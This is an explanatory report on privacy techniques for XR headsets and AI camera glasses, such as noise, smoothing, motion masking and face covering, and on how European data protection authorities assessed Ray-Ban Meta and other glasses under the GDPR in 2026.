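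Current headset assistants differ in how much visual data they collect. Siri in visionOS 27, the Vision Pro software that Apple announced in June 2026, takes a single snapshot of the wearer's view when they ask about it, according to APH Networks' *Apple's Vision Pro Sees the World With AI in VisionOS 27*. Gemini Live on the Galaxy XR can take in video continuously. Twenty questions to Siri would produce 20 images, while a ten-minute live session at one image a second would produce 600. But a snapshot can't help someone who wants to know when a pan starts to smoke or whether they are folding paper correctly.

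The trigger can also be less intrusive. Engadget's *visionOS 27 brings the new Siri to Apple's headset* (2026) reports that wearers can start Siri by looking at its floating icon and speaking. In principle, the assistant's microphones could stay off until the wearer looks at the icon, although Siri still responds to "Hey Siri".

*PrivacEye* (2018) describes an older prototype that took the opposite approach, with a camera that ran by default. Steil, Koelle and colleagues fitted a mechanical shutter to the front camera of a head-worn eye tracker. Software closed the shutter when it classified the situation as sensitive, based on the video and the wearer's eye movements. The closed shutter blocked the video, so the software used eye movements alone to determine when to reopen it. The team tested the method on everyday footage from 17 people, who had marked the sensitive parts themselves, and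 judged it effective.

A closed shutter stops collection more completely than software can, and people nearby can see it. But the camera has to film a private scene briefly to recognise it. The wearers also labelled which scenes were sensitive, and bystanders may disagree with them.

### Fewer and rougher readings

Some apps need a continuous stream but can work with an imperfect one. The headset can pass on only every tenth reading, round each position to a grid, or average each reading with the ones before it. *Toward Multimodal Privacy in XR* (Ibragimov, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) compared how well such methods hide a person's identity. One of its datasets covers 38 people who read, drew and handled objects while wearing a headset. The test was whether a model could match each person's second session to their first.

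The model identified the right person from unaltered gaze data 52.6% of the time. Each test compared only nine or ten people, so guessing would have been right about 10% of the time. The team then altered the gaze direction by an average of no more than 2 degrees. According to earlier research, people can still select things accurately by eye within that limit. Rounding lowered the model's success rate to 46.7%, and dropping some readings lowered it to 36.2%. Smoothing, which averages recent readings and gives the newest the most weight, lowered it to 27.6%, removing most but not all of the model's advantage over guessing.

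Smoothing adds delay. An average of this kind over the last 30 readings, at 120 readings a second, lags about 80 milliseconds behind the eye. That would matter in a fast game, but not in a museum app that counts which paintings people look at. The headset also can't use smoothed data to draw its own picture, because delays beyond 15 to 20 milliseconds can cause motion sickness. It has to use the precise data itself and send smoothed data to everyone else.

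Whether reducing sensor data counts as minimisation depends on where the reduction happens. If the sensor takes fewer readings, nobody collects the rest. If the headset takes every reading but makes them less precise before sending them, the recipient collects less. A company that uploads the full stream and reduces it on its server has already collected everything, so it can claim only to keep less.

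### Adding calibrated noise

Random noise makes individual readings unreliable while leaving averages roughly correct. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise is enough. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be a procedure that computes a result and adds noise to it. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

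P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

One person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means better protection and more noise.

Suppose 10,000 headsets measure how many seconds their wearers look at a certain button, up to 10 seconds each. One person can then change the total by at most 10 seconds. The standard method adds random noise to the total, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10/ε. If ε is 0.5, the scale is 20 seconds and the standard deviation is about 28 seconds. For a true total of 30,000 seconds, the typical error is about 0.1%, and one person's participation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

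In that version, the company collects everyone's true figure and adds noise to the total, which protects people from whoever reads the statistics but does not reduce collection. Each headset could instead add noise of that size before sending its figure, so the company never receives the true one. The 10,000 errors then add up to a standard deviation of √10,000 × 28, or about 2,800 seconds, which is 9% of the total. That may still be accurate enough to find a button that nobody looks at. A small developer with 100 users would get an error of 280 seconds on a total of 300 and learn almost nothing.

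Sensor streams are harder to protect than totals because every reading reveals a little more about the same person. Suppose a headset has to protect a whole hour of gaze data, or 432,000 readings over a range of 40 degrees, with ε = 1. If it divides ε equally among the readings, the noise on each one needs a scale of 40 × 432,000, or about 17 million degrees. With more refined accounting, the noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of readings, but its scale is still tens of thousands of degrees. Bozkir and colleagues also note in their survey that longer gaze signals need more noise, which makes them less useful.

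Researchers therefore usually apply differential privacy to summaries of the stream, such as the blink rate in each second. Even these summaries are related over time, since someone who blinks a lot now will probably blink a lot a second later, and an attacker can use such patterns to filter out the noise. Bozkir (2021), in *Towards Everyday Virtual Reality through Eye Tracking*, accounts for this by splitting the signal into chunks and adding noise to its frequencies instead of its individual values. One variant uses the differences between successive values to weaken the relationship over time.

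Adding noise to gaze data can hide who someone is and still leave the data useful for a narrow task. Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, recorded the gaze of 20 people reading in virtual reality. Adding noise prevented one model from recognising the readers, while another could still tell what type of document someone was reading. *For Your Eyes Only*, by David-John, Butler and Jain, later reported similar results across seven datasets with two other techniques. Recognition fell to the level of guessing, and accuracy on document types stayed above 72%. One of the techniques, k-anonymity, makes each record indistinguishable from those of at least k − 1 other people. A company can apply it only after collecting data from many people, so it suits a research archive better than a live headset.

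Noise can also fail because an app can average it out. Suppose a headset hides the wearer's height by adding fresh random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to every reading of head position. If the wearer stands still for one minute, an app receiving 90 readings a second can average 5,400 of them, which shrinks the error to 10/√5,400, or about 0.14 centimetres. The headset can prevent this by choosing one random offset and keeping it for the whole session. But if the app can link 30 sessions through the wearer's account, it can average across them and get within about 2 centimetres of the true height.

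Some defences are also too slow for live use. Ibragimov, Wilson and colleagues point out that Kalεido, which adds differentially private noise to gaze data, delays it by 80 milliseconds every 2.3 seconds.

### Changing how the wearer seems to move

A more ambitious method alters the movement so that a gesture such as a wave is still recognisable but no longer looks like that particular person's. Deep motion masking does this by training two neural networks against each other. One learns to alter recordings while keeping them realistic, and the other learns to recognise the person. The first improves until the second can no longer recognise the person reliably.

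Ibragimov, Wilson and colleagues tested masking on 46 Beat Saber players. Their model recognised 80.4% of the players from unaltered body motion, 76.1% with ordinary noise added and 41.3% with masking. When they also rounded the masked positions to a grid, recognition fell to 26.1%, compared with 2% for guessing. They required each method to preserve at least 80% of the original game score.

That requirement is less strict than it sounds, because it allows a player to lose a fifth of their points, which a competitive player would hardly accept. For slower apps, the team allowed the head and hands to be out of place by up to 21 centimetres on average. Earlier research found that users still performed adequately within that limit, but an avatar whose hand is 21 centimetres off will visibly miss a cup it should be holding.

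Average distance is also a poor guide to what people will accept. Ibragimov and Ragan (2026), in *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?*, showed altered Beat Saber recordings to 286 people. Each person saw five recordings, altered by the same method (noise, smoothing or fewer readings) and off by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 11 centimetres. They rated whether the movements looked misplaced or badly timed, how much privacy risk remained, whether they trusted the method, and whether they would share the recording. Their ratings of the movements, risk and trust explained much more of their willingness to share than the distance did. Prior experience with virtual reality also made a difference, so results from one group of users may not hold for another.

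The same study explains why a leaderboard cannot just ask players to alter their motion before uploading it. The site needs the original to check the score, and a player could use the alteration to cheat, for example by extending their reach. In the design Ibragimov and Ragan consider, the site receives the original, verifies the score and publishes only an altered version. This protects players from strangers who download recordings, but not from the site. To meet the data minimisation principle, the site would also have to delete the original once it no longer needs it to settle score disputes.

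Designs can also preserve more function by altering only the features that identify the person. One example, listed in the review by Ibragimov and colleagues, is *Obscuring the 'Who,' Preserving the 'What'* (2026), in which Ahmed and colleagues apply targeted obfuscation to eye-tracking features and evaluate it with 36 participants. The approach is promising because most apps need only a few features. But the evaluation used a single attack model, which is weak evidence for telling customers that their gaze data is anonymous.

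### When one stream gives another away

A headset records several streams at once, and whoever receives them can choose which to use. The table shows how often the model of Ibragimov, Wilson and colleagues recognised the 38 people doing everyday tasks:

| Protected streams | From gaze | From body motion | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
| Gaze only (smoothing) | 27.6% | 72.4% | 72.9% |
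| Motion only (masking and smoothing) | 52.6% | 21.1% | 33.6% |
| Gaze and motion | 27.6% | 21.1% | 26.3% |

Smoothing the gaze data nearly halves recognition from gaze alone, but barely reduces it when an attacker also has the body motion data. In the third row, recognition is 33.6% from both streams but 52.6% from the untouched gaze alone, so an attacker would do better to ignore the masked motion. The highest figure in each row is therefore the one that matters to the wearer, and protecting both streams lowers it from 80.3% to 27.6%.

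Results were similar for 26 people doing a fast-paced cooking task, where recognition from both streams fell from 92.3% to 30.8%. These tests compared only six or seven people at a time, so guessing would be right about 15% of the time. Recognition would be harder among a million customers, but even a small remaining signal can narrow the list of candidates, and the attacker may have months of recordings.

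Apps on Apple's Vision Pro get no gaze data, but an app still receives the wearer's hand movements if the wearer allows hand tracking. A regulator should therefore consider all the data an app receives together, including the account name, which can identify the wearer without any need to recognise them from their movements.

Most published tests also favour the defence. In the review by Ibragimov and colleagues, 26 of the 50 papers test only attackers who don't know that the data have been altered, and only five report results for both informed and uninformed attackers. Informed attackers, who can, for example, train their model on altered recordings, consistently do better. Of the 50 papers, 42 cover protection against recognition but only six address health or bodily signals, so there is little evidence that hiding someone's identity also hides signs of their health, such as a tremor.

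### Blurring eyes and faces

Images need different treatment from motion data. A company that wants to share pictures of eyes for research or development might blur them or add noise to hide the texture of the iris. *Trade-offs in Privacy-Preserving Eye Tracking through Iris Obfuscation* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that these pictures stayed useful for estimating gaze, but recognition software based on deep learning could still identify people. Style transfer, which changes the appearance of the iris while keeping the shape of the eye, hid identity much better, but it needs a lot of computing power, a serious drawback on a battery-powered headset.

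*PrivateEyes* (Gupta, Muthumariappan and colleagues, 2026) generates a new picture of an eye looking in the same direction as the original. The method reduced iris recognition accuracy by about 50%, and gaze estimation was more than 10% better than with competing methods. A company could use it to share pictures more safely, but a 50% reduction is far from anonymity, and the company must first take the original picture.

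The usual proposal for protecting bystanders is to detect faces in each image and blur them before storing it. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov showed in 2016 that neural networks trained on blurred or pixelated faces can learn to recognise the people in them. Covering each face with a solid block avoids this problem because it leaves none of the face in the image. The software can still miss faces. If it misses 1% of them, each miss is independent, and a passer-by's face appears in 100 frames, the chance that at least one frame shows it uncovered is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Even when every face is covered, the recording still contains people's clothes, voices and walks.

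Wearers won't want their friends' faces covered in holiday videos, and an assistant can't describe people's expressions to a blind wearer if their faces are covered. Covering faces doesn't interfere with reading a street sign, though. The company avoids collecting faces only if the glasses cover them before storing or sending the image. Covering them on a server reduces what the company keeps, but by then it has already collected the faces.

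### Comparing gaze without seeing it

Data normally have to be decrypted before they can be used, but some techniques can compute on data that stay encrypted. *Secure Storage and Privacy-Preserving Scanpath Comparison via Garbled Circuits in Eye Tracking* (Ozdel, Nader and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this to compare scanpaths, the sequences of points at which people's eyes rest. Two laboratories could use it to find out how similarly their participants look at a picture, without showing each other the recordings.

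A computer can carry out any such comparison as a series of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. In a garbled circuit, one party replaces the 0 and the 1 on every wire with random labels. For each gate, it encrypts the output label for each of the four combinations of inputs. The other party holds only the labels for the actual inputs, so it can decrypt just one of the four, and it can't tell whether that label stands for 0 or 1. It continues gate by gate, and only the final similarity score becomes readable.

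In a second version, a server stores the encrypted scanpaths so that their owner can go offline. To split the key between the server and the authorised user, the system compares it with a random mask bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. For example, a key of 1011 and a mask of 0110 give a masked key of 1101. Neither the mask nor the masked key reveals anything on its own, and the system combines them only inside the garbled circuit.

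On three datasets, the results closely matched those of the unencrypted methods. Encryption added computing time and network traffic, which Ozdel and colleagues consider manageable. There is no recognition rate to compare, because the other party never sees a recording. But the protection depends on both parties following the protocol, and on the server and the user not pooling their halves of the key. The score can also reveal identity, because a new recording that scores very close to a named person's may well come from the same person.

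This is a form of minimisation for the laboratory, which receives only a score, but it is a security measure for whoever recorded the gaze, who still needs a reason for having complete scanpaths.

### When the model runs on a server

An assistant that describes a scene usually needs a model too large to run on the glasses or phone. Garbled circuits are impractical for a model this large because each multiplication takes hundreds of gates, and the model performs billions of multiplications for every word of its answer.

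Apple tries to make its servers verifiable. According to its Vision Pro user guide, some AI requests go to servers it calls Private Cloud Compute. The headset checks a server's identity and configuration before sending it anything, and the server can run only software that Apple has signed. Independent experts can inspect that software, and the wearer can generate a report of the requests the headset has sent.

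This makes it much harder for anyone at the data centre to copy the image secretly, but the image does leave the device. It can also reveal part of the gaze information that Apple withholds elsewhere. Siri takes its snapshot of whatever the wearer is looking at, so a snapshot sent to a server shows roughly where their eyes were pointing, even if no gaze reading is sent with it.

Camera glasses rely on other computers even more, and software besides the manufacturer's own assistant may receive their images. In September 2025, Meta announced a toolkit that lets developers' phone apps use the cameras and microphones of its glasses. An app that receives only a result such as "button 5", rather than the image, does not get everything else in view.

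The phone could still reduce the image before sending it. To translate a menu, it can recognise the text itself and send about 200 words, a little over a kilobyte, instead of a photo of several megabytes that also shows the next table. The translation may suffer if the menu is handwritten or if a picture of the dish would have clarified its name. But once phones can read most menus reliably, a provider that always uploads the whole photo will find it hard to argue that it needs to. The phone can remove less for a question such as "what style is this building?", because the model needs an image of the façade. In that case, the phone can only crop the image and cover the faces of people walking past.

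## Who is responsible for what AI glasses record, and what have authorities found?

A phone can crop a photo and cover strangers' faces before uploading anything, but the GDPR requires this kind of design only of controllers. AI glasses have at least two possible controllers. The wearer points the camera and asks the question, and the provider decides what its software does with the image. Several European authorities examined such glasses in 2026. Most of their findings concern people who are recorded without knowing it, so it matters which of the two is responsible to those people.

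### When the household exemption covers the wearer

Private individuals, as well as companies, may have duties over what their glasses record, because the CJEU has interpreted the household exemption narrowly. It did so in three cases, all under the directive that preceded the GDPR and contained the same exemption.

In *Lindqvist* (C-101/01, 2003), a woman who taught in her Swedish parish put up a web page about her colleagues and mentioned that one had injured her foot. The Court held that publishing information on the internet, where an indefinite number of people can read it, is not part of private or family life. It reached the same conclusion in *Buivids* (C-345/17, 2019), where a man filmed officers in a Latvian police station and posted the video on YouTube. He might still be able to rely on the exception for journalism, however.

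*Ryneš* (C-212/13, 2014) goes further, because the homeowner had not published anything. After repeated attacks on his house, he had mounted a camera under the roof that recorded his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. The Court held that a camera covering even part of a public space points outwards from the private sphere, so its use is not purely personal. But it added that his interest in protecting his family and property could still justify the recording, so someone who loses the exemption may well have the legal basis they then need.

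Read literally, *Ryneš* would make everyone who films a street for the family album a controller. A fixed camera that records the same footpath day and night is easy to distinguish from a tourist's clip, but glasses are somewhere in between, because their wearers go wherever tourists go but have a camera at eye level that few people notice.

The EDPB cites all three judgments in its statement of October 2026. In its view, the exemption ends when the wearer shares a recording with an indefinite number of people on a public social media account, or uses the glasses for official, professional or political activities. It says the exemption is narrow and depends on the circumstances, but not whether it covers a wearer who films strangers on a tram and shows the video to nobody.

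Two authorities have been stricter. *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (anoni.net, 2026) reports that the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), advised in September that filming other people is almost always prohibited, though strictly personal or household use may be an exception. Hamburg's authority concluded in the same month that wearers may not record anyone outside their close friends and family, except in rare cases of legitimate interest. Its reason, quoted in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* (Reuter, 2026), is that people who do not notice the recording cannot give informed consent.

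According to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, Hamburg's data protection authority says the household exemption covers a grandparent filming a birthday party, but a commuter whose assistant can analyse other passengers' faces, clothes or conversations is more like someone operating a body camera. The authority also considers the exemption unavailable where others suffer a foreseeable disadvantage, such as being recorded covertly. That last view is open to challenge, because *Lindqvist* and *Buivids* concerned the size of the audience, *Ryneš* concerned the place the camera covered, and none of the three depended on whether people could see the camera.

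### What the company cannot pass on

Companies remain subject to the GDPR even when the wearer is exempt. In its statement, the EDPB says a provider that is a controller should not rely on wearers to meet its own obligations, including the duty to inform people whose data it processes. Telling customers in the terms of use to ask everyone's permission is therefore not enough to meet those obligations.

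When the EDPB published the statement, it suggested measures companies could take themselves, such as bright lights, audio signals or a distinctive design. It also reminded them that any new use of the data must be compatible with the purpose for which it was collected, so purpose limitation still applies to an image after the assistant has answered. But the statement is only "preliminary guidance", so an authority could fine a company only for breaching the GDPR itself, not for ignoring the statement.

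National authorities have often asked more of the wearer. France's CNIL warned that smart glasses can capture other people's images and voices almost invisibly, and that a recording light has a limited range and does not come on at all for some uses. It also released an action plan. According to *A view from Brussels*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the CNIL's plan and guidance from Norway's authority both largely leave it to citizens to behave properly, for example by telling people nearby that they are recording.

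Relying on wearers to tell people about the glasses makes some sense, since only the wearer knows when they are about to film a stranger, but it can't work in a crowd. Someone who walks past 500 people in a railway station and spends ten seconds explaining the glasses to each would need about 83 minutes. The provider could at least make every pair of glasses signal recording in the same way.

Wearer and provider can also be joint controllers. In *Fashion ID* (C-40/17, 2019), an online shop had embedded Facebook's "Like" button, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. The CJEU held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By analogy, a wearer outside the exemption might share responsibility for uploading a stranger's image, but not for everything the provider later does with it.

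| Use of the glasses | Wearer | Provider of the AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a letter at home | Exempt | Controller if it decides how to process personal data in the image |
| Sending a video to one friend | Exempt | Controller for any use it decides on itself |
| Posting a video on a public account | Controller | Controller for any use it decides on itself |
| Asking about strangers on a train | Controller according to Hamburg; the EDPB gives no general answer | Controller |
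| Any recording of strangers that goes into AI training | Joint controller according to Hamburg | Joint controller |

The last row comes from Hamburg's view that the exemption cannot apply if a wearer leaves Meta's training setting switched on, because the data then serve a purpose outside the wearer's private life. On this view, many wearers would become joint controllers because they didn't change a setting they may never have seen. Whether Meta may train on such data is a separate question.

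A private person who is a controller must have a legal basis, inform the people they film and answer their requests for access. Hardly any wearer is equipped to do this. This could mean that the law expects too much of individuals or, as the two authorities conclude, that people should not film strangers with these glasses.

### What Hamburg found in the glasses and the app

On 10 September 2026, Hamburg's data protection commissioner published the most detailed examination so far. Its 53-page report covers the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer, released in 2023, and sometimes compares it with the second generation.

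According to PPC Land, the team took the glasses apart, intercepted the Meta AI app's traffic on an Android phone, unpacked the app and requested copies of the data Meta held on the test account. The team found a 12-megapixel camera, five microphones and 32 gigabytes of storage in the glasses. It could not read the storage chip, which had no accessible contacts, or most of the app's communication with Meta, which was encrypted.

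One of the decrypted connections carried diagnostic data. Each time the app synchronised, it sent the phone model, the operating system and kernel versions, and a lasting device identifier. Developers may well need the first three to find out why an app crashes on certain phones. The identifier needs more justification because it links all of one person's reports. That is useful for tracing a recurring fault, but not for counting how many phones have it.

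The app kept a log on the phone of every voice command. It also recorded when the assistant was listening, processing or inactive, and the text it read back to the wearer. These answers can reveal as much as the questions, for instance if the wearer asked about a medicine.

Some results were in Meta's favour. The wake phrase worked almost only when the wearer said it, which the team attributed to the position of the microphones. Similar words, such as "metamorphosis", occasionally activated the assistant, but it usually detected the error and stopped recording. The software also masked faces with a circle before storing some images locally. Responding mainly to the wearer and masking faces both reduce what the glasses collect about bystanders.

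The app's database also contained tables with names such as "face_group" and "face_low_confidence_pair", which suggest a system for recognising and grouping faces. The tables were empty, and the tests did not show that the glasses recognised anyone. But PPC Land also reports that in June 2026, the magazine *WIRED* and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, described face recognition software in the product that users could turn on manually to identify people the glasses had encountered before. Meta changed the software later that month. The tests and the June description may concern different versions.

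An empty table contains no personal data, so it breaches neither purpose limitation nor data minimisation. But the example shows that a company could use the same camera for a new purpose with little change, and a software update could make that change long after the sale. A single test of a pair of glasses therefore shows only what the tested version does.

Deleting data was complicated. In autumn 2025, wearers could not delete all their conversations with the assistant at once. An update in spring 2026 added a button to do so, but wearers' questions also remained in a separate voice log, which they had to clear through another menu. If they withdrew consent to the storage of voice recordings, Meta stopped saving new ones but kept the old ones. The "Data & Privacy" menu only let them export their data.

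Hamburg treats the two logs as a failure of transparency and user control. They also raise a question of data minimisation, since under *Schrems* a company may keep data only for as long as the purpose requires. A wearer who deletes a conversation shows that they no longer need it, so Meta would have to name another purpose for the copy in the second log. Article 17 gives people a right to have data such as the old voice recordings erased if they withdraw their consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping it.

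The team could see what the wearer sees and what the phone stores, but because the traffic is encrypted, they could not see how much of each image reaches Meta's servers or how long it stays there. Those two facts matter most for assessing data minimisation.

### The recording light

Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a white LED on the front that is supposed to warn people nearby when the glasses are recording. Nicolaus (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, reports that Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that the light is hard to see in many settings, especially outdoors in sunshine. Usually only people who are close and almost directly in front of the glasses can notice the recording.

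The light on the glasses signals some uses more clearly than others. It flashes brightly for about a second when the wearer takes a photo. During video recording, it alternates between dim and bright on the first generation and between off and bright on the second, and people notice the second generation's pattern more easily. When the wearer asks the assistant about the surroundings, the light glows weakly on the first generation and stays off on the second.

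Data minimisation favours taking a single image to answer a single question over recording a video, because it collects far less data. But bystanders are least likely to notice this use, so a company has to limit what it collects and separately make the collection visible.

According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Meta says the camera stops working if someone covers the light. The Hamburg authority found two ways around this. Certain stickers and paints hide the light from view but let enough daylight through to the sensor that is meant to detect a cover. The glasses also check the sensor only at the start of a video, so a wearer can begin filming and then put a finger over the light. In July, Meta announced that its glasses would disable the camera if they detect that someone has tampered with or destroyed the light, which addresses a drilled-out LED more than a sticker. It also said it would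 remove advertisements and accounts offering such modifications.

The AP's tests suggest that the problem is not limited to Meta. In September and October 2026 it tested six AI camera glasses on sale in the Netherlands. Only one had a light that was noticeable from some distance in everyday conditions, and five kept recording after the testers covered the light. Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) reports that the AP did not name the models because it had tested only a sample. Without the names, buyers cannot avoid the worst models, and manufacturers and outside researchers cannot check the results.

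By contrast, *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, sees no grounds for banning smart glasses at present because the LED shows when they are recording. German telecommunications law bans devices that look like everyday objects and serve to record people secretly. The regulator used this ban in 2017 against Cayla, a doll with a microphone.

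Hamburg's report omits the distances and angles from which the team looked at the light, which weakens its evidence. But the AP came to a similar result with its own tests, so the finding is probably sound. The two German authorities also apply different laws. The ban on spying devices depends on what a product is designed for, whereas the GDPR requires that the person in front of the camera actually receive certain information. A weak light could therefore be enough to show that Meta did not design the glasses for secret filming, yet give a passer-by almost no information.

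A bright recording light alone would not satisfy Hamburg's data protection authority. According to PPC Land, the authority's report cites a 2025 CJEU judgment on body cameras in Swedish public transport, under which people must learn the essential facts, such as who is filming and why, at the moment of recording. An LED can show that a camera is on, but not whether the image goes to a photo album or to an AI provider's server.

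The public seems to want clearer signals too. In a survey the CNIL conducted in January 2026, 67% of respondents saw smart glasses as a threat to privacy. In the German survey by Bitkom, 82% considered a clearly visible sign of recording important, and 43% had already used such glasses or would like to.

### Where the recordings go

All the AI features that the AP tested sent data to external servers, mostly outside the EU. Users did not learn which AI models processed their data or which companies received it, and those companies may use it to train new models. The privacy statement in the app for one pair of glasses named Singapore, but the testers found traffic going to a server in China. If the statement is wrong about the country, users can hardly rely on what it says about purposes.

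On several models, someone nearby could connect to the glasses without the owner's login details, then take pictures or download any the owner had not yet moved to their phone. One pair made a recording during the tests without the user noticing. The unauthorised access is mainly a breach of the GDPR's security duty, but it also shows the value of collecting less, because glasses that delete each image after answering the user's question leave an intruder little to download.

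In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that contractors in Kenya were reviewing footage from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to help improve the AI, and that some of it was intimate. Meta replied that recordings stay on the wearer's device unless the wearer shares them, that contractors sometimes review what people share with Meta AI, and that it filters this material first to protect people's privacy. *Meta Faces UK And US Investigations Over AI Smart Glasses Privacy Concerns* reports that the United Kingdom's data protection authority then opened an inquiry and that a class action was filed in the United States.

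Even if the household exemption covers a couple filming at home, it does not exempt Meta here. If the contractor works on Meta's instructions, Meta remains responsible as the controller. The wearer's acceptance of a privacy policy does not cover the partner who walked past undressed.

Purpose limitation is the obvious objection to such reviews. The wearer shared an image to get an answer, but the company labels it to improve its product, which the EDPB's guidelines on voice assistants treat as a separate purpose. Data minimisation is also a concern, because a reviewer checking the translation of a menu needs to see the menu and the translation, but not the rest of the room. Meta's filter could be a good solution, depending on how often it works.

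The reports rely largely on workers' accounts. These accounts are strong evidence that intimate footage reached reviewers, but they do not establish how often this happened or whether the wearers knew they were recording. Only someone with access to Meta's systems could establish either, and no European authority has published findings on these questions.

### Blind wearers

The case for camera glasses is strongest for blind people. The glasses' assistant can tell them which bus is arriving or what a sign says, which a white cane or guide dog cannot do. In July 2026, Meta donated 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland.

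Hamburg accepts that navigation, recognising objects and taking part in social life can be legitimate interests that outweigh those of a bystander. It gives some weight to the fact that other people can often recognise a blind wearer by a cane, a guide dog or an armband. But it wants to decide each case individually, so wearers cannot be sure before they leave the house whether they may use their glasses. A blind person also cannot see whom they would have to inform.

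The AP also sees legitimate uses for people with poor sight or low literacy. Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026), which describes the tests, adds that these users especially depend on correct answers. The testers found mistakes in reading medicine leaflets, and during a simulated resuscitation, one pair repeatedly gave the message that an ambulance was on its way when nobody had called one. A blind user may have no easy way to check whether the assistant has misread a leaflet.

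Assistive use is easier to defend under purpose limitation and data minimisation than its intrusiveness suggests. The purpose is specific, a less revealing sensor often cannot do the job, and the wearer normally does not need the image after hearing the answer. For example, a blind person's need to know which bus is arriving is a reason to process a picture that also shows the people at the stop. That need ends when the assistant has answered, so the same reasoning does not justify a provider keeping the image or showing it to a contractor.

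Assistive use is harder to fit into a product ban because a sighted buyer can use the same glasses to film people secretly. The Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's state governments, has asked for the German ban to cover devices that are technically capable of recording unnoticed but still allow their use as aids for people with disabilities. The request is a comment on a draft bill, and parliament may not adopt it. Bitkom wants accessibility to be a mandatory criterion in any assessment and prefers better product design to bans.

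### Pending cases and missing decisions

The Irish Data Protection Commission is Meta's lead authority, so it would normally draft any decision on how Meta processes data from the glasses. In 2021, it and Italy's authority questioned Facebook, as Meta was then called, about the first Ray-Ban model, and the Irish authority asked the company to demonstrate that the LED worked. The Irish authority has not published a decision on the glasses since.

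Hamburg's data protection authority, which has examined the glasses most closely, has full powers over wearers in its own territory. But it can impose only urgent measures on Meta, and these last up to three months unless the EDPB extends them. It used this power in 2021 to prohibit Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. The EDPB refused to make the measure permanent and asked the Irish authority to investigate instead.

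On 19 November the AP advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use and suggested that owners of premises ban them in their house rules. It has not ordered anyone to stop selling them. The same day, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom criticised the AP for leaving "peeping glasses" on the market despite safety risks (*Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt*, 2026). The AP's vice-chair, Monique Verdier, argued that a simple ban would give society some breathing space at first but could not last.

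Consumer and campaign groups have turned to other laws:

- HateAid, a German digital rights group, filed a criminal complaint against Meta and retailers in August (Reuters' *German advocacy group lodges criminal complaint over Meta AI glasses* (2026) covers the filing). It relies on the ban on disguised recording devices, and Notebookcheck notes that a breach can carry up to two years in prison.
- The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) announced on 24 November that it had sued Ray-Ban before Berlin's higher regional court. It argues that the online shop fails to tell buyers before the sale that they may themselves be legally responsible for data about other people.
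- vzbv has also started proceedings against Meta over what it considers misleading advertising and an inadequate light. Neither company had agreed to its demand to stop, according to anoni.net.
- A court in Amsterdam is due to rule by 24 December 2026 in another case about such glasses.

The suit against Ray-Ban is about how responsibility is divided. If vzbv wins, the shop would have to warn customers that the product may make them data controllers, which might deter more buyers than any guidance has.

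By early December 2026, no authority appears to have issued a binding order or a fine that applies purpose limitation or data minimisation to AI glasses. The published findings rest mostly on other rules:

| Finding or argument | Source | Rule it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The light is hard to see or easy to cover | Hamburg, AP | Transparency |
| Wearers rarely have a valid reason to record strangers | Hamburg | Legal basis |
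| Meta usually lacks grounds for training on bystanders' data | Hamburg | Legal basis |
| Users cannot tell who receives their data | AP | Transparency |
| Strangers can connect to the glasses | AP | Security |
| Deleted questions survive in a second log | Hamburg | Transparency and user control, with a link to data minimisation |
| New uses must be compatible with the original purpose | EDPB | Purpose limitation, but without a finding about any product |

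One likely reason is that the other rules are easier to test from outside the company. Anyone can put a sticker on a pair of glasses and check whether the camera keeps running. To show that a company collects more than it needs, an authority has to know what data reaches the company's servers, who accesses it and when it is deleted. The GDPR lets authorities demand this information, and Article 5(2) requires the company to be able to show that it complies. For Meta's glasses, the Irish authority is in the best position to ask.

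## Do learning systems need more data than minimisation allows?

When an authority asks why a company keeps recordings after the assistant has answered, the company may reply that it uses them to train its models. Data minimisation allows only the data that the purpose requires, but a developer often finds out what data a model needed only after collecting it and training on it. A valid legal basis for training does not solve this problem.

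Models usually improve with more examples, especially varied ones. Nobody knows for certain beforehand which details of a recording will help. Some of the events that matter most, such as falls, are so rare that a developer has to monitor people for a long time to record enough of them. An assistant that can look up its user's past becomes more useful the further back its records go.

### Training robots on first-person video

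The demand for data is easiest to see in robotics. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but no comparable stock of recorded robot movements exists. Developers usually produce these recordings by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *HumanScale* that even a low-cost teleoperation station costs about $20,000, and that all public robot recordings total about 20,000 hours. The DROID dataset contains 350 hours, which took 50 people twelve months to collect.

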